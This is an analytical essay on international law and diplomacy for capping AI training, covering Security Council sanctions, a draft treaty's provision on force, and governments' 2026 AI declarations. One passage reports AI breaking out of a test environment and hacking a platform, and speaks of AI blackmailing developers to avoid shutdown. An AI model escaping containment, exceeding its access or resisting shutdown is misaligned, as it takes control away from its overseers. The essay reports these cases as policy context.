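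The UN Security Council could order every country to cap AI training, and authorise sanctions or even force against any that refused. The sanctions would not breach WTO rules, which make an exception for UN sanctions. Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

If the United States and China both wanted to stop the UAE from exceeding a cap on AI development, they would have a fair chance of getting a UN Security Council resolution. Russia would veto any such resolution against itself. The Council could therefore enforce a cap on most of the world, but not on its five permanent members, at least two of which lead in AI.

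### Whether a treaty can license an attack

Members can give up their own right to object. In the African Union's founding treaty, members agreed that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether that would justify an intervention that the state's current government opposed, but the state did at least consent once. Article XII could have a similar effect among members.

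If the UAE stays out of the treaty, it has not consented to the use of force against it. Two other states cannot create a right to bomb it by making a treaty between themselves, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty. The same problem arises with a country that has left the treaty, because MIRI's draft says that former members remain subject to Protective Actions.

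If Article XII conflicts with a peremptory norm, the whole treaty would be void, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention doesn't allow states to remove only the conflicting provision. A court would probably avoid this by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter permits. Negotiators could remove the doubt by stating that limit in the text, but Article XII would then add little to members' existing rights against non-members.

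### Force in defence of human rights

States have used force to protect human rights, but few claim a legal right to do so. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to stop atrocities in Kosovo, without authorisation from the Security Council. An independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Britain claims a legal right of humanitarian intervention, but a large group of developing countries rejected any such right in 2000.

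At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed on a narrower idea, the responsibility to protect. Each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If it manifestly fails, other states may use force, but only through the Security Council. The Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, and NATO's campaign ended with the overthrow of the government. Russia and China thought NATO had exceeded its mandate, and later vetoed several resolutions on Syria.

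The human-rights ground is therefore subject to the same veto. It also covers little of what the AI treaties are about. Social scoring is not one of the four crimes, and neither is a reckless training run, because crimes against humanity involve a deliberate attack on civilians. The list would cover a government that used AI to carry out genocide, but only because it covers genocide by any means.

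Gill does accept that some unlawful uses of force may be excusable, and mentions Kosovo and the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962. He thinks force can be excused only if negotiation had virtually no chance and the force went no further than the emergency required. Article XII's limits would help an attacker meet these conditions. They are more useful for judging an illegal attack afterwards than for permitting one.

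### Would a written threat prevent war?

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary to survive. If governments came to believe that a foreign project would kill everyone, they would attack it with or without Article XII. MIRI says the draft tries to prevent such attacks by giving governments alternatives, such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. Writing down the rules for an attack also lets the drafters limit it.

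Yudkowsky adds that force should be predictable so that countries can avoid it. Wars have started because a leader misjudged what others would fight for, as Saddam Hussein may have done before invading Kuwait in 1990. Yudkowsky would tell North Korea plainly that the great powers will destroy an unmonitored data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, predicts that even a sceptical leader would not want to test a coalition whose members sincerely feared for their lives.

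Clear warnings probably prevent some wars, but warning that members will bomb an outsider's data centre could itself break the UN Charter, even if no strike follows. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it.

Critics also think the policy would make war more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance between great powers instead of threats of preventive war. A threat works best when the other side can comply without giving up much, and few governments would consider it a small sacrifice to close their leading AI companies because a rival told them to. If China gave the United States such an ultimatum about OpenAI, Americans would be more likely to put air defences around the company's data centres than to comply.

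States could also easily abuse a rule about credible evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. States may also use AI safety as a cover for rivalry. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), one American think tank has suggested striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching human-level AI first. China would find it hard to tell such an attack from one meant to save humanity.

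Whether an attack would save lives depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. If the project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, stopping it would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the chance were 0.1%, stopping it would save only 8 million, fewer than the attack would be expected to kill. The attack would also have to stop the project permanently, but a state that has just been bombed has a strong reason to rebuild underground.

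North Korea is a hard case for the drafters. Yudkowsky doubts that it would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. But the United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994 and decided against it, even though North Korea then had at most one or two nuclear bombs, along with a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. North Korea is now believed to have around 50 bombs. Article XII would be most credible against countries that can't retaliate, which are also the countries a chip embargo is most likely to stop.

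## Which grounds governments accept, and whether one treaty can combine them

Treaty members would need fewer embargoes and threats if most governments joined willingly, and whether governments do so depends on which reasons they find convincing. In 2026 many of them accepted the risk of catastrophe as a reason to test frontier models. But they did not mention human rights or ask for a limit on training in either of their two main joint statements. Campaigners and UN officials have been more willing to treat AI as a threat to both human rights and human survival.

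### Appeals that use both grounds

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). A red line is an AI use or behaviour that states agree to prohibit outright. The signatories warned of engineered pandemics and loss of human control, as well as mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. They wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

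The campaign left the choice of red lines to governments, but its website gave examples. According to the news site CoinGeek, these included killing people without meaningful human control, social scoring, mass surveillance, and releasing agents that could hack critical infrastructure. The website also suggested a ban on developing AI that can copy itself without permission or that nobody can switch off, which would apply before any release. People who cared only about surveillance could sign the call alongside people who cared only about extinction. This helps to collect signatures, but it leaves governments to work out what they would ban. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted in September that there was no international agreement on red lines, and there was still none in early December.

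Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, treats existential risk as a human rights matter. In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

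Türk objected to what a system can do, whoever uses it. By contrast, the EU's bans all concern how people apply AI, as The Next Web notes, and the June report from Türk's office had concentrated on deployment. In the speech, he asked countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification. But he did not name a threshold or ask for a moratorium.

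A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, and that people should judge AI's risks mainly by their impact on human rights. He wanted host states to verify what models can do, and to require companies to report serious incidents and to look for and reduce the harm they do to people's rights. He also objected to companies alone deciding "which risks the world must accept", which is close to the consent argument.

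Türk seems to use "existential" loosely, to include serious harms short of extinction. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that his letter refers to existential risks "to every aspect of our lives", and that a spokeswoman explained that powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Measures milder than a training cap might prevent some of these harms, such as a long power cut. The looser meaning therefore makes the warning easier for a sceptical government to accept, but weaker support for a ban.

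A lawyer could cite both the speech and the letter as further evidence that a threat to life from AI is reasonably foreseeable, though neither binds any state.

### What governments have signed

Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which a group of leaders issued on 21 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, while Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counts 22 countries. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names but represents only 20 countries, because it includes the Commission's president and both Finland's president and its prime minister. The higher figures probably come from counting Finland twice and, in Aguirre's case, counting the Commission as a country. Other leaders could still add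 their names.

The 20 include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not among them, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

The leaders asked for three things:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
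- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

If a company trained a model past such a threshold, this would therefore lead to a meeting, and the tests could also be delayed until training was over.

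The Paris call followed on 9 November, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day's version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries because Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had since signed. It omits the civil society groups and the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies.

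The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. The omission matters little for a promise to test models, but a treaty limiting training would depend on verification.

The Paris call goes further than the Call for Control in one respect. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models "including during training and internal use", so the promise covers unreleased models. But each company decides when to shut its models down, and the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French group that helped to organise the red lines call, thinks the Paris call is too weak. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

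The table compares the four appeals.

| Appeal | Main reasons | Mentions human rights? | What it would do about development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Catastrophe and rights abuses | Yes | Prohibit some kinds of AI, which governments would choose |
| Türk's speech and letter, September 2026 | Existential risk as a threat to rights | Yes | Set red lines, with no threshold yet |
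| Call for Control, September 2026 | Safety and security | No | Test models before deployment |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | No | Test models and be able to halt training |

The leaders who signed the Call for Control wrote that states and companies must develop and use AI "in line with international law", which includes human rights law. The Paris signatories promised to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions". But the dangers they described were mostly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes control. These governments evidently accept catastrophic risk as a reason to test models, but they have not accepted it as a reason to stop training them, which the October 2025 statement on superintelligence demanded.

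Some campaigners want much more. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Call for Control by asking for licences before development as well as before release. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Poorer countries are also concerned about access to AI. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. A treaty on training could allow shared chips if inspectors monitored them, but a government that wanted to train its own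 frontier model would still object to a low cap.

### What the United States and China accept

The day after the Call for Control appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone, comparing people who hold it to people who warned about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice.

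Yet later that month he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still opposed global rules, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither government has explained what those guardrails are.

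The most specific commitment concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States and China still disagree about AI chips and export controls.

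Trump seems more willing to bargain with China than to accept rules from a UN agency. A treaty run by the two countries, like MIRI's draft, fits this attitude better than the institution proposed in the Call for Control. But the treaty would still require each country to accept inspections by the other, which goes far beyond a safety channel.

China's record suggests that it doesn't decide what to sign by whether a text mentions human rights. In February 2025 it joined about 60 countries and organisations in a statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The statement called for AI to be "human rights based". The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that it did not go far enough on national security. China then did not join the November 2026 Paris call, which has no human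 rights language. It can apparently accept a vague reference to rights in a non-binding text, but a ban on scanning faces at protests would be much harder for it to accept.

Nearly everyone in these talks can agree on "human control". The phrase appears in the Call for Control and in Xi's appeals, and Bessent's account of the weapons agreement comes close to it. But someone worried about extinction takes it to mean that people can stop the AI, while a human rights lawyer may take it to mean that an official takes responsibility for each decision. A police officer who personally approves every arrest of a peaceful protester keeps the AI under human control but still violates the protester's rights.

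Even "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. Trump has told American officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House said Xi agreed to the term. A treaty that banned superintelligence without defining it might appear to ban chatbots. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty term takes a special meaning if the parties intended it to, so a good definition would solve the problem.

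### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people who work on discrimination and surveillance don't want to share a treaty with people who fear extinction. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published by Gebru, Bender and colleagues in 2023, criticised a call for a six-month pause in AI training. They argued that the call directed attention to imagined future dangers when companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. If they are right, adding extinction risk to a rights treaty could make governments neglect the people the treaty was supposed to protect.

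Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

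This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at once. It is weaker evidence about governments, because reading a headline takes a few seconds, while a foreign ministry may have three people working on AI and one week of negotiations to prepare for.

The history of AI summits suggests that diplomats' attention shifts. eTrade for all argues that the February 2025 Paris statement ended a focus on long-term risks that began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and gave more weight to jobs and consumer protection. Twenty-one months later, Macron hosted the signing of a text that was devoted to safety and omitted discrimination. Safety and social concerns may have displaced each other in turn.

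But governments can work on harmful uses of AI and catastrophic risk separately. In 2026 the EU added two bans on harmful uses and kept its rules on systemic risk. The distraction argument is a stronger objection to covering everything in one meeting or treaty than to discussing extinction at all.

### What one treaty could gain

A treaty based on both human rights and catastrophic risk would give human rights bodies a reason to consider AI development. If it capped training and gave the right to life as one of its purposes, the UN Human Rights Committee could treat the cap as evidence of what reasonable protection of life requires when reviewing a country. This would be most useful against a state that had ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not joined the AI treaty. The Committee could not make that state comply, but the state would have to explain why it allowed what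 most others prohibited.

A combined treaty would also matter to more people. Kenya's government can do little about a training run in California, and it may reasonably care more about foreign companies selling Kenyan employers hiring software that discriminates. If the treaty dealt with both, Kenya would have a better reason to join and to defend it later.

Human rights groups might also bring support, and some already go beyond individual complaints. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business gives priority to AI risks that are systemic, cross-border and "potentially irreversible". It also asks what leverage governments have over companies that refuse to cooperate, a question that applies to any treaty on frontier AI.

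Because only a few countries can make AI chips, wide treaty membership matters more for making chip controls acceptable than for enforcing them. An embargo by 150 countries looks less like an American attempt to hold back rivals than an embargo by five does.

### What it could lose

The greatest danger is that a dispute about surveillance or speech would prevent an agreement on AI training. China would probably reject strict limits on facial recognition. Guterres counts AI-generated falsehoods among AI's dangers to peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but the United States would resist rules on them. When it ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it refused to be bound by an article against war propaganda and incitement to hatred where that would restrict free speech.

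Suppose there is a 30% chance that China and the United States would both accept a training cap by itself. If the treaty also has one article that China has a 50% chance of refusing and another that the United States has a 50% chance of refusing, and either refusal ends the talks, the chance of success falls to 7.5%. Even if the extra articles brought in other states, no number of them could replace these two.

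Negotiators could let each country opt out of the article it disliked by entering a reservation. But under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation is invalid if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The more firmly the preamble commits the parties to human rights, the harder it becomes to let China reject the article on surveillance.

The Cold War provides examples of both linking human rights to other negotiations and keeping them separate. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly because the Soviet government was preventing many Jews from leaving. The Soviet Union responded by abandoning a trade agreement, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Arms control talks, which were not subject to that condition, continued.

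But in August 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which combined commitments on security and human rights. It wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's borders, and the human rights commitments were not legally binding. Soviet dissidents cited these commitments when criticising their government, which imprisoned many of the critics. States can evidently accept an agreement that combines security and human rights when it offers them something they badly want and the rights commitments are weak. They would have to accept stronger commitments in a combined AI treaty with binding rules on surveillance.

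#### Inspectors with two jobs

Vague aims would also make inspection harder. An inspector can compare a data centre's chips and electricity use with its declared training runs, but can't measure whether a model respects human dignity. Some rights rules, such as a ban on inferring employees' emotions, are precise enough to check, but inspectors would need to see customers' data and police files, which governments guard much more closely than the number of chips they own.

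Governments can more easily admit inspectors who have one job and do only that. Suppose inspectors looking for a secret training run in a Chinese data centre find a system that tracks Uyghurs. If the treaty covers both catastrophic risk and human rights, they have to report it. This would help the Uyghurs if China let the inspectors in, but China would have a strong reason not to. In the 1990s, Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying for the United States, and American press reports in 1999 confirmed that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes.

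A combined treaty might also be easier to escape. If protecting privacy were essential to its purpose, the United States could call Chinese surveillance a material breach and try to suspend the whole treaty, including the cap on its own training. Negotiators could prevent this with a clause keeping the cap in force even if the articles on rights were suspended, but the result would be close to two separate treaties.

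### One principle for both dangers

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) offers a neater way to combine the grounds. A negative right requires others to refrain from something, such as killing or torture, while a positive right requires them to provide something, such as health care. The paper proposes using negative rights both as the basis for international regulation and as limits that engineers build into AI systems.

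Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that autonomous systems need general principles for avoiding harm because they will encounter situations their developers never foresaw. Binding rules based on those principles will work only if most countries accept them and they are specific enough for engineers to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky think negative human rights can meet both conditions, because states have already accepted many of these rights in treaties and courts have applied them to thousands of cases.

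The proposal's most attractive feature is that one treaty with a single purpose could cover both an AI that tortured one prisoner and an AI that killed everyone, because both would violate the same kind of rule.

Human rights law is less helpful for deciding what developers may train. A developer can make an AI system respect the right to life only if it knows how to make the system obey, and people who fear extinction doubt that anyone does. States could forbid training any powerful model unless its developer first proved that it would respect negative rights. But current tests can't prove this, so the treaty would probably still need something like a cap on training compute.

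Rights that allow exceptions would also cause problems. Police with a warrant may search a murder suspect's phone despite the suspect's right to privacy. A model would have to judge whether the warrant was valid or refuse to help with any search. Different governments would want different exceptions. States would find it easier to agree on a list limited to unlawful killing and torture, but that list would leave out surveillance and discrimination, the main concerns of many human rights groups.

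### Separate treaties

States have already started on separate treaties. The Council of Europe convention deals with human rights, and governments have agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons. A third treaty could limit AI development, and the United States and China could join it without first settling their differences over facial recognition. Each treaty could have its own rules for inspection and withdrawal.

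The disadvantage of separate treaties is that states would choose the ones that restrict them least. China might accept a training cap but avoid every limit on surveillance, while countries without frontier developers might sign a training treaty that doesn't restrict them at all.

A framework with separate protocols would be a compromise. Under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may add others later. China accepted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1998 and the United States in 2009. An AI framework could have one protocol on training and others on particular uses, so that a country could reject one without leaving the others. But the training protocol would have to be compulsory for countries able to build frontier models.

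A separate treaty on AI development could still include human rights. Its preamble could mention the right to life, which no government openly rejects. Its articles could let researchers appeal against penalties and protect the privacy of messages that inspectors read. These provisions would govern how states enforced the training limits without giving inspectors authority over police cameras.
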